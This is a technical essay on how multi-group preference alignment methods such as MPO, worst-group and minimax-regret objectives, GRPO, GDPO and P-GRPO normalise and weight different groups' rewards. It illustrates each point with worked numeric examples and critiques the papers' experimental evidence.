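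None of these zero points determines the unit of each group's scores. If we multiply group 2's scores by five, the rule based on the best response switches from a lottery of 33% A and 67% B to one of 67% B and 33% C.

### The zero point in MPO

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) argues that a worst-group rule needs normalisation, because if one group's reward is lower than every other group's for every response, the optimal policy will depend largely on that group. Without normalisation, it would in fact depend on that group alone, because that group would be the worst off under every policy. In the three-response example, subtracting two points from group 2's scores is enough to cause this.

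This is a good argument if the levels are arbitrary. But if the group really is worse off whatever the model says, the egalitarian rule implies giving it full control, and normalisation removes the reason for doing so. We can't determine which case we are in from rewards learned from comparisons.

The method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), replaces each reward with

P(r(x, y)) = r(x, y) − β log E[exp(r(x, y′) / β)],

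where the average runs over responses y′ from the reference model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues take this formula from Rafailov and colleagues, who used it to choose one reward function from each set of equivalent ones. Adding a constant to a group's rewards raises both terms by the same amount, so the constant cancels.

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives the three responses equal probability. For group 1, the average of e⁶, e⁴ and e⁰ is 153, and its logarithm is 5.03. The same calculation gives 1.31 for group 2.

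| Response | Group 1, normalised | Group 2, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | −1.31 |
| B | −1.03 | −0.31 |
| C | −5.03 | 0.69 |

If we maximise the lower expected score without a KL penalty, the policy produces A 24% of the time and B 76%. With the penalty that MPO includes, it produces A 47% of the time, B 39% and C 14%.

Wang and colleagues prove that one group's normalised rewards can't all lie below another's, which is weaker than their claim that the formula puts the rewards on a shared scale. Group 1's scores still span six points and group 2's still span two, so the formula gives the groups a common zero point but not a common unit.

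The subtracted term has a natural interpretation. Kim and colleagues prove that a term of this form equals the highest value any policy can achieve after paying the KL penalty. Their result concerns a single reward function, but it applies to each group's reward separately. For group g, the normalised reward therefore measures the policy against the best the group could do with a model of its own. Writing π_g for the group's own optimal policy, a line of algebra gives

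E[P(r_g)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_g).

The left side is what MPO maximises for the group that does worst, and the right side is the negative of that group's alignment gap. MPO therefore minimises the policy's largest divergence from any group's own optimal policy. In the example, both groups have a gap of 0.745. Chakraborty and colleagues' definition of harm fits this rule better than it fits their own.

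β controls how far the policy can move from the reference model, and it now also affects what counts as a group's fair claim. The subtracted term approaches the score of the group's best response as β approaches zero, and the group's average score under the reference model as β grows. A developer who raises β only to keep training stable therefore also moves the rule from measuring shortfalls towards measuring gains.

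### What the MPO experiments measured

MPO needs no reward models once each group has its own policy, because the solution is a weighted product of those policies:

π(y | x) = Π π_g(y | x)^λ_g / Z(x, λ).

The weights λ_g are non-negative and add up to one. Wang and colleagues prove that the best weights minimise the average of log Z(x, λ) over prompts. In the three-response example, group 1's policy gets a weight of 0.40 and group 2's gets 0.60. Their algorithm starts from equal weights, samples responses from the reference model, and adjusts the weights a little at each step. (The printed version leaves out a division by the reference model's probabilities, which the derivation requires. This makes no difference if those probabilities are equal.)

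They first tested the method on film reviews with Llama 3.2-3B. Half the data favoured positive sentiment and half favoured brevity, and they used DPO to train a policy on each half. The weight on the sentiment policy settled at 0.386. The resulting mixture did better on the normalised worst-group objective than the reference model, a policy trained on a pooled reward, and mixtures at six other weights from 0 to 1. This shows that the algorithm found a good solution for that objective, but the result can't show that the zero point is the right one, because the researchers used the same zero point to score every policy.

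The larger test used Qwen 2.5-7B and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which combines the single-objective models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the reference model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, leaving out ties.

| Penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
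|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| β = 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| β = 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | **46.3** |
| β = 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| β = 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| β = 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | **53.1** |

MPO has the highest minimum at both settings, but the table has no error bars. With 400 decided comparisons behind each figure, the difference between two independent win rates would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. MPO's 1.7-point lead over MaxMin-RLHF at β = 0.1 would then be well within the noise, and its 7.0-point lead at β = 0.5 would be about two standard errors.

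The experiment doesn't show that MPO's zero point caused the improvement, because MPO and the MaxMin-RLHF baseline also differed in their rewards, training algorithm and unit. The baseline z-scored the outputs of three reward models from other developers and trained with PPO, while MPO combined policies that the researchers had trained with DPO on their own data. Z-scoring already prevents one reward from staying below the others, so the baseline didn't have the failure that motivates MPO.

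The training and the evaluation also used different measures. MPO minimises a shortfall from each objective's own best policy, but the evaluation used win rate, which measures a gain over the reference model. At β = 0.1, MPO won fewer than half of the helpfulness comparisons, so the judges found its policy less helpful than the reference model. This can happen because minimising shortfalls doesn't require a gain over the reference model on every objective.

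At β = 0.1, the humour policy received almost no weight. An objective needs no weight in MPO when another has the largest gap, so this alone does not show that humour was neglected. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmlessness policy already earned a high humour reward. However, judges preferred that policy's humour to the reference model's only 46.3% of the time, so a high reward does not guarantee that judges will see an objective as well served.

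### When the worst-off group is just the noisiest

Ramesh and colleagues avoid arbitrary zero points by giving more training weight to groups with a high loss, which depends only on differences in reward. But a group's loss also has a floor, and the floor differs between groups. If a group chooses X over Y with probability p, and the model predicts this probability exactly, the average log loss is

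−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The lowest possible loss is 0.325 for a group that chooses X 90% of the time and 0.673 for one that chooses it 60% of the time. Even when both groups reach these minimums, a worst-loss rule treats the second as worse off. With the step size of 0.5 used earlier, and ignoring sampling noise, the second group's weight would rise from 50% to 85% in ten steps, although more training could not improve its predictions.

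This does no lasting harm if the model can give each group its own answer, though it slows learning for the other group. It matters more if both groups must share one policy. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives X and Y equal probability. The probability that the policy produces X then equals the predicted chance that someone prefers X. The last three columns of the table show that probability under each rule.

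| Group 1 chooses X | Group 2 chooses X | Lowest average loss | Lowest worst loss | Lowest worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 76% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, both groups prefer X. The worst-loss rule matches group 2 exactly, with no adjustment for group 1, because any move towards group 1 would raise group 2's loss, which is already the higher of the two. The last column uses excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss it could have. With this measure, the model produces X 76% of the time, and each group's loss is 0.064 above its minimum.

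It isn't clear how much this problem affected Ramesh and colleagues' experiments. They explain that a group is harder to learn from when its responses are close in reward or preference probability. Such a group also tends to have a higher floor, so their synthetic tests may mix difficulty with noise. Their survey test largely avoids the problem because the labels recorded only each country's most common answer to a question, so they never contradicted one another.

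### Subtracting the loss that can't be removed

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss. A group's regret is how much lower its loss could have been with a model made for that group alone. The paper studies prediction across several data distributions, each of which can stand for a group.

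The paper illustrates the difference with two distributions. One always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. A model must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both averages, and its loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, steady distribution | Loss, noisy distribution | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
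| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

The worst-loss rule gives 0.6, which is close to the noisy average but far from the steady one, because the noisy distribution has a loss of at least 0.25 whatever the estimate. Minimising the largest regret gives 0.3, which is equally far from both averages.

Language modelling provides less artificial evidence. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) reports that models trained with an objective that concentrates on the highest-loss topics focused almost entirely on difficult ones, such as long news stories. It proposes subtracting a baseline for each topic, so that training targets the avoidable part of the loss. In a toy example with news and reviews, models trained this way did relatively well on both. The paper studied topics in text prediction rather than groups with conflicting preferences, but the mechanism is the same.

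Regret also has a weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge with a second example. I set the small difference in their example to 0.01.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.50** |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | **0.51** | 0.51 |

Minimising regret selects the second model, which has a loss 0.01 lower than the third for group 1 but 0.50 higher for group 2. Agarwal and Zhang say that the third is arguably the right choice. Neither rule selects the first model, but it determines the result because it sets group 1's floor at zero. Without it, the floor would be 0.50 and minimising regret would select the third model. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases could arise from overfitting, where a model does so well on one group that no shared model could match it.

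A developer also has to estimate the floor. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, do this in three stages:

1. Train a separate model for each group to make that group's loss as low as possible.
2. Estimate each of these losses on fresh data.
3. Train one shared model to minimise the largest excess over the estimates.

They also give a version that runs the separate models and the shared model side by side, so a developer can stop at any time. They prove that errors in the estimated floors shrink quickly enough for the method to work nearly as well as if the floors were known. The proof assumes the losses are convex, which isn't true for a whole language model.

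Small groups would be the hardest case. If a group has too little data to train a good model of its own, its estimated floor will be too high, so its excess will look smaller than it is and the shared model will be trained with too little weight on that group. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the excess of groups with more data, because their floors are easier to estimate. If the smallest group had 10,000 examples and another had a million, the larger group's excess would count about nine times as much. This weighting is statistically sensible, but it would undo much of the protection that a worst-group rule is meant to give a minority.

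Excess loss also differs from a shortfall in reward. If a response leads by two points and the model predicts no lead, the excess loss is 0.33. If it leads by six points and the model predicts four, the excess loss is only 0.01, although both errors are two points. When a lead is already large, changing it hardly affects choice probabilities, so a loss gives little weight to errors about a group's strongest preferences.

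Subtracting the floor also doesn't show why a group is noisy. In the second row of the table of choice probabilities, group 2 chooses Y 60% of the time, and the excess-loss rule favours group 1's choice by 67 to 33. That is reasonable if group 2's preference is mild. But if its members would choose Y 90% of the time when taking more care, the right answer is the even split in the bottom row. The worst-loss rule gives an even split in both rows, but only because it ignores strength of preference whenever two groups disagree about a single pair.

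### An experiment that would separate the measures

To test how much the arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards matters, a developer could fit one reward model to each group and keep these models fixed. Starting from the same reference model, with the same algorithm and β, the developer would train one policy to maximise the lowest raw reward across groups, one to maximise the lowest gain over the reference model, and one to minimise the largest shortfall from each group's own best policy. The developer would then add five points to one group's rewards and train all three again, reporting each group's expected reward on its original scale for every policy. The policy trained on raw rewards could change a great deal, while the other two should stay the same apart from variation between training runs.

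To test the losses, a developer would have to change how noisy a group's labels are without changing what the group wants. Suppose simulated groups 1 and 2 both choose X 90% of the time, and the developer replaces three quarters of group 2's labels with coin tosses. Group 2 would then appear to choose X 60% of the time, but the developer would know that 90% was still the right answer for both groups. If the two groups share a policy, the worst-loss rule should cut the policy's share of X from 90% to 60%, and the excess-loss rule should cut it to 76%.

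None of the experiments described here holds the rewards and the algorithm fixed while changing only the zero point. Ramesh and colleagues come closest to separating loss from shortfall, since they report both for their synthetic tests, but they trained their worst-group policies only on loss.

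## How the training algorithm changes the weights again

After a developer sets the units, zero points and weights of the groups' rewards, a training algorithm uses those rewards to update the policy. Many algorithms normalise the rewards again to keep training stable. This second normalisation can undo the first and can change the balance between groups without anyone deciding to change it.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

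Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response with the rest of its "group", meaning a batch of responses to the same prompt. For each prompt, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Sample several responses from the current policy, for example 4 or 16.
2. Calculate the reward r_j of each response.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage, A_j = (r_j − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of that batch.
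4. Raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower the probability of the others, with a limit on the size of each change and usually a KL penalty.

If four responses earn 1, 2, 2 and 5 points, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. PPO has to train a second network to predict rewards, but GRPO uses the batch mean instead.

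When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. If the rewards belong to groups with weights w_g, the advantage of response j is then

A_j = Σ w_g (r_g,j − mean of r_g) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted total. Every group's reward has the same divisor, so the balance between groups on that prompt stays as the developer chose it. But s differs from prompt to prompt, which changes how much each prompt counts.

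This example again has two prompts, each with two possible responses, X and Y. On the first, group 1 prefers X by 6 points and group 2 prefers Y by 0.1. On the second, group 1 prefers X by 1 point and group 2 prefers Y by 0.6. The groups have equal weights, and the policy currently gives X and Y equally often. The table shows how far X's advantage exceeds Y's.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
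| Average the rewards, subtract the mean | 2.95 | 0.20 |
| Average the rewards, subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Normalise each group's reward, then average | 0 | 0 |

GRPO, in the second row, pushes equally hard towards X on both prompts, although the average reward favours X about fifteen times as strongly on the first. Suppose β is 2 and the reference model gives X and Y equal probability. The optimal policy for the averaged rewards then produces X 81% of the time on the first prompt and 52% on the second. With large batches, GRPO's normalised updates instead balance the KL penalty when X reaches 76% on both prompts, whatever the size of the reward difference.

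GRPO's division can reverse the outcome when one habit of the model affects many prompts. Suppose the average reward favours concise answers by 3 points on one kind of prompt and detailed answers by 0.2 points on a second kind that is twice as common. If the model learns a single style for both, the averaged rewards favour concise answers by 3 to 0.4. After the division, each prompt has equal influence, so detailed answers win by two to one. A group that cares strongly about a few prompts, such as students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, therefore loses influence even though its weight hasn't changed.

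Some developers leave out the division and subtract only the mean, which preserves both the balance between groups and the balance between prompts. Liu and colleagues name two examples, the variant Dr. GRPO and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, and say the purpose was to reduce a bias linked to question difficulty.

### Normalising each reward first

The last row of the table reverses the order. GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the batch before adding them up:

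A_j = Σ w_g (r_g,j − mean of r_g) / s_g,

where s_g is the standard deviation of group g's own rewards for that batch. It then normalises the totals once more across all the prompts in a training step. This last division uses one number for everything, so it keeps the updates at a steady size without altering any balance.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed the same formula without the final step. Their argument is that the reward with the larger spread otherwise dominates. They prove that, with large batches, the correlation between one reward and the combined advantage is

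(σ_i² + X_i) / (σσ_i),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X_i is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising first makes both 0.71.

The effect is stronger when groups disagree. In the three-response example, with the policy giving A, B and C equally often, the combined advantage correlates at 0.996 with group 1's reward and −0.96 with group 2's. Training therefore pushes the policy almost directly against group 2's preferences. Normalising first gives both groups a correlation of 0.09, so the algorithm pushes the policy weakly towards B, which neither group dislikes much.

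This dominance comes from adding the rewards, not from GRPO, and would be just as strong without the division. Anyone who thinks group 1's wider spread reflects a stronger preference would want group 1 to dominate. Normalising first also doesn't guarantee equal correlations when there are more than two groups. If two groups want the same thing and a third wants the opposite, the correlations are 1, 1 and −1. So if a developer splits one group into two like-minded halves and gives each half a full weight, that group could outvote another that it previously only balanced.

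Ichihara and colleagues also prove that changing any reward's unit or zero point leaves the order of the advantages unchanged when each reward is normalised first. They present this as a convenience, because developers can use reward models without tuning their scales. But it means that GDPO undoes any earlier decision about units. After GDPO's normalisation, the advantages would be the same whether a developer had averaged the rewards as learned, corrected them for each group's noise or rescaled them by a frozen standard deviation. Of the developer's earlier choices, only the weights w_g would still affect the advantages.

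In the Pell Grant example, if the sampled responses differ only in whether they mention the grant, combining before normalising favours mentioning it, while normalising before combining favours leaving it out, as rescaling did. With only two kinds of response, the algorithm in effect takes a weighted majority vote.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for normalising first. They consider two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response scores 0 on both rewards, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it scores 1 on one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for scoring 1 on both, which seems right, though subtracting only the mean would also double the advantage.

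The GDPO paper also claims that GDPO can distinguish between three responses with equal totals, as when the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because each reward's normalised scores are the exact negative of the other's, so they cancel. If the rewards belonged to two groups with opposite preferences, neither method would learn anything from these responses.

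GDPO produces more distinct advantage values than GRPO as the number of responses or rewards grows. It therefore keeps finer distinctions, but these may not reflect the balance the developer wanted.

### What happens to the stated weights

Normalising each group's scores before combining them replaces the stated weight w_g with an effective weight proportional to w_g / s_g, as z-scoring did earlier. But s_g now comes from a few responses to one prompt, so the effective weights vary between prompts and change as the policy learns.

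Suppose a developer trains a model with two rewards, one for correct answers and one for staying within a length limit, and each reward is 0 or 1. The model samples 16 responses, of which eight are correct and one is too long. The standard deviations are 0.50 for correctness and 0.24 for length. If correctness has a weight of 1, the length reward's share of the total weight is as follows.

| Stated weight on length | Stated share | Effective share |
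|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 34% |

As the model learns to keep its answers short, violations become rarer and the spread of the length reward shrinks, so each remaining violation counts for more. When all 16 responses to a prompt are within the limit, the length reward has no effect on that prompt.

Liu and colleagues found that stated weights had less effect than expected. They trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with this pair of rewards and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Only the lowest weight clearly increased the share of over-long answers. They explain that the model maximises the easier reward first, whatever its weight. The change in effective weights may contribute to this under GDPO, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO was also insensitive to the weights. Giving the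 length reward only to correct answers worked better.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, make the case for combining first. Their fidelity proposition states that combining and then normalising gives a positive multiple of the objective with the stated weights, whereas normalising first gives a multiple of an objective with the weights

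w̃_g = (w_g / s_g) / Σ (w_k / s_k).

The two sets of weights are the same only if every reward with a positive weight has the same spread, which is always the case when one reward has all the weight. No weight can change by more than a factor of κ, the ratio of the largest spread to the smallest. In the length example, κ is 2.07.

The paper is about controlling a hybrid lorry, not a language model. The policy balances six quantities, such as fuel use, battery ageing and exhaust emissions, and has to finish each trip with the battery close to a target charge. The proof uses only the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so it applies equally to groups' rewards. However, it covers only a single batch. Across prompts, combining the rewards before normalising them still gives more influence to prompts where the total reward varies little.

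When the researchers moved the normalisation ahead of the weighting, the trained policy's final battery charge varied little with the stated preference and exceeded the permitted range by up to 0.3 percentage points. They retrained only once for this comparison. They attribute part of the problem to the constraint on the final charge, which has no close counterpart in training a language model on several groups' rewards.

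They also summarise the choice fairly: "Each placement preserves one object and distorts the other." Combining first preserves the stated weights, while normalising first preserves equal influence. But preserving the stated weights is valuable only if those weights refer to known units. Rownak and colleagues divide each cost by a fixed reference value before training, so a weight of one sixth has a definite meaning. When rewards are learned from comparisons, equal weights don't show how much a point is worth to each group, so preserving them preserves whatever units the reward models happened to have.

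A developer can give groups equal influence without GDPO by dividing each group's rewards by a frozen standard deviation before combining them. This equalises the groups' spreads, as GDPO does, and the effective weights stay fixed during training. The developer can then either subtract only the mean or accept that GRPO's division will alter the balance between prompts.

The worst-group rule is less sensitive to the order. MaxMin-RLHF picks the group with the lowest expected reward and trains on that group's reward alone, so normalising the advantages changes the size of each step but not which group it picks. If group 2's steps become larger, the loop takes fewer of them. In the three-response example, with small steps and no KL penalty, the policy should still settle close to the lottery of 40% B and 60% C. This holds only if the algorithm compares the groups' expected rewards before normalising,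 because every group's advantages average zero within a batch.

### Results for accuracy, length and other objectives

The evidence for GDPO comes from rewards that measure qualities of a response, not from groups of people. Liu and colleagues tested it on calling software tools, with rewards measuring correctness and format, and on mathematics, with rewards measuring correctness and length. The table gives some of the results, including those on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

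| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second measure, GRPO | Second measure, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% correct format |
| Tools, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% correct format |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% too long |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% too long |
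| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% too long |

GDPO does better than GRPO on both measures in every row. The tool results are averages over five training runs. AIME was GDPO's best mathematics test, though. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one.

Subtracting only the mean did badly on the tool task. The 1.5B model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format had little influence on the total. GRPO's division probably helps because, when all responses to a prompt are equally correct, it amplifies the remaining differences in format. A group with a narrow range of rewards could be neglected in the same way, so a developer who leaves out the division needs to choose the rewards'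 units carefully beforehand.

Ichihara and colleagues trained a model to translate English into Japanese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. The table shows the results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model better than the original.

| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to original |
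|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Each reward normalised first (MO-GRPO) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one case, the GRPO model got a readability score of 0.99 by answering in English. Readability mattered only if the answer was a translation, so it was plainly wrong to let readability decide the outcome just because its scores had a larger spread. It's harder to call this wrong when the rewards with the larger spread belong to a group of people, because their preferences matter in their own right.

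Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent chose among 50 options. The best option was mostly the same under all three rewards, but the noise in them had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Normalising the rewards first helped the agent find good options faster. A wide spread in this simulation was pure noise, so dividing by it was right. The simulation did not include a reward whose wide spread reflected higher stakes, and the argument for averaging learned rewards relies on that case.

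Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a similar problem when they trained models on both the share of sampled answers that agreed with a response's answer and the model's confidence. When they combined the two signals first, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as agreement did, and accuracy fell.

An independent comparison gives GDPO weaker support. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times with each method. On average, GDPO raised the usefulness score from 5.11 to 5.17 and the harmlessness score from 6.41 to 6.44, but the harmlessness gain was smaller than the variation between runs. On mathematics, GDPO's answers were shorter than GRPO's (1,392 tokens on average, compared with 1,568) but less accurate (59.3%, compared with 60.7%). We would expect this if normalising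 first had given the length reward more weight.

The weights can change again after the advantages are normalised. Each reward's advantages produce a gradient, a direction of change in the model's parameters. Fang and colleagues point out that when these gradients are added, the longer one dominates. Two groups with equally spread advantages can have gradients of very different lengths. This can happen, for example, if one group's preferences follow a consistent pattern that the model can learn with one change, while the other's vary from response to response. Their method, ORPG, partly equalises the two lengths when the gradients point in compatible directions. It scored higher than GRPO and GDPO on usefulness, harmlessness and mathematical accuracy, though its mathematical answers were much longer, at 2,554 tokens.

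### Personalized GRPO

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MPO, do study groups of people in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. They argue that GRPO favours some groups over others and propose a version called P-GRPO. In their setting, the prompt describes the user, and each response gets a reward only from that user's group. A batch therefore never mixes groups, and the groups affect one another only because they share a model.

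They illustrate the problem with responses that either pass, for a reward of 1, or fail, for a reward of 0. If a group's pass rate is ρ, the mean reward is ρ and the standard deviation is √(ρ(1 − ρ)). The expected absolute advantage under GRPO is then

ρ · (1 − ρ)/√(ρ(1 − ρ)) + (1 − ρ) · ρ/√(ρ(1 − ρ)) = 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

In this simple case, training pushes up the log-odds of passing with a strength equal to half the expected absolute advantage. Without the division, the expected absolute advantage would be 2ρ(1 − ρ). The table compares three groups.

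| Pass rate | Subtract the mean only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

GRPO's normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation, reduces the imbalance in influence between groups. Without the division, the group with a middling pass rate has 2.8 times as much influence as the groups with very high or very low pass rates. With it, the ratio falls to 1.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the normalisation suppresses the high and low groups, but the imbalance arises because responses that nearly all pass, or nearly all fail, give the algorithm few contrasts to learn from. Dividing by the variance instead would give all three groups equal influence.

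P-GRPO replaces the batch's statistics with running ones. For each group of people p, it updates a mean μ_p and a standard deviation σ_p with every reward that the group's responses have earned since training began, and calculates

A_j = (r_j − μ_p) / σ_p.

If every prompt for a group has the same pass rate, as in the example, these statistics settle at ρ and √(ρ(1 − ρ)). GRPO uses the same values, apart from sampling noise, so P-GRPO also gives 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 and doesn't fix the imbalance it was meant to correct.

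The methods differ when some of a group's prompts are harder than others. Wang and colleagues show that P-GRPO's advantage equals GRPO's multiplied by s/σ_p, where s is the batch's standard deviation, plus a constant for the whole batch. The constant has no effect on the expected update if the responses are equally long and no limit on the size of the change applies. Suppose responses pass 90% of the time on half of a group's prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. Each batch has a standard deviation of 0.3, but the group's rewards as a whole have one of 0.5, so P-GRPO's expected update from this group is 60% as large as GRPO's. If a second group's responses pass half the time on every prompt, its expected update is the same under both methods. The second group then has 2.8 times as much influence as the first again, as it does when the algorithm subtracts only the mean.

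Running statistics do have advantages over GRPO's. Like rescaling across prompts in the X and Y example, they preserve differences in stakes between a group's prompts, because σ_p is the same for all of those prompts. They are also less noisy than statistics computed from a few responses. When every response in a batch fails, GRPO provides no training signal, while P-GRPO still makes each of those responses slightly less likely.

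### Results for each preference group

Wang and colleagues tested P-GRPO on four datasets.

| Dataset | Groups | Task |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Ten clusters of users by age, gender and occupation | Choose the next film a user watched from four |
| Synthetic reviews | Seven invented people with different musical tastes and writing styles | Write a song review |
| Goodreads | Five star ratings | Write a book review |
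| KGRec | Ten clusters of users by listening history | Describe the next track a user played |

Of the four datasets, only MovieLens and KGRec contain groups of real users. In all four, rewards came from comparing the response with a known answer or reference text, using the same formula for every group. The groups' rewards therefore had the same unit and zero point, and no group had to accept a response chosen for another.

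The table shows accuracy on MovieLens with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters. Stratified GRPO normalises each cluster's rewards separately, using only the current training batch. VPL, a method from Poddar and colleagues, infers a description of each user.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
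| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO, one set of statistics for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, twenty clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters with random labels | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

P-GRPO with ten clusters is the only method in the main comparison whose gain over GRPO is statistically significant (p = 0.009). Separate statistics for each cluster also seem to contribute to the gain, since accuracy is 2.7 points lower with one set for everyone and 3.6 points lower with random clusters.

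The evidence that P-GRPO treats groups more equally is much weaker. Wang and colleagues call it the most equitable method in the main comparison, but Stratified GRPO and P-GRPO with a single set of statistics both have slightly smaller gaps. They acknowledge that random labels should have nearly the same effect as a single set, yet the gaps for those two differ by 8.3 points. A difference of about a point between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is more equitable. Of the eight settings tested, twenty clusters gave the smallest gap. With fifty, the gap rose to 26.9 points, which the researchers attribute to clusters with too little data.

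For the writing tasks, results are reported by group only for KGRec and Goodreads. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared responses from models trained with P-GRPO and GRPO, and chose P-GRPO's more often in every cluster on both datasets. P-GRPO's overall win rate varied with the judge and its instructions, from 67% to 75% on Goodreads and from 50.1% to 56% on KGRec. P-GRPO therefore won clearly only on Goodreads, where the "groups" are star ratings. Its advantage was small on KGRec, where the groups are clusters of listeners. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-OSS-120B chose the two models' KGRec responses almost equally often, but a second judge, Gemma-2-27B, chose P-GRPO's 56% of the time.
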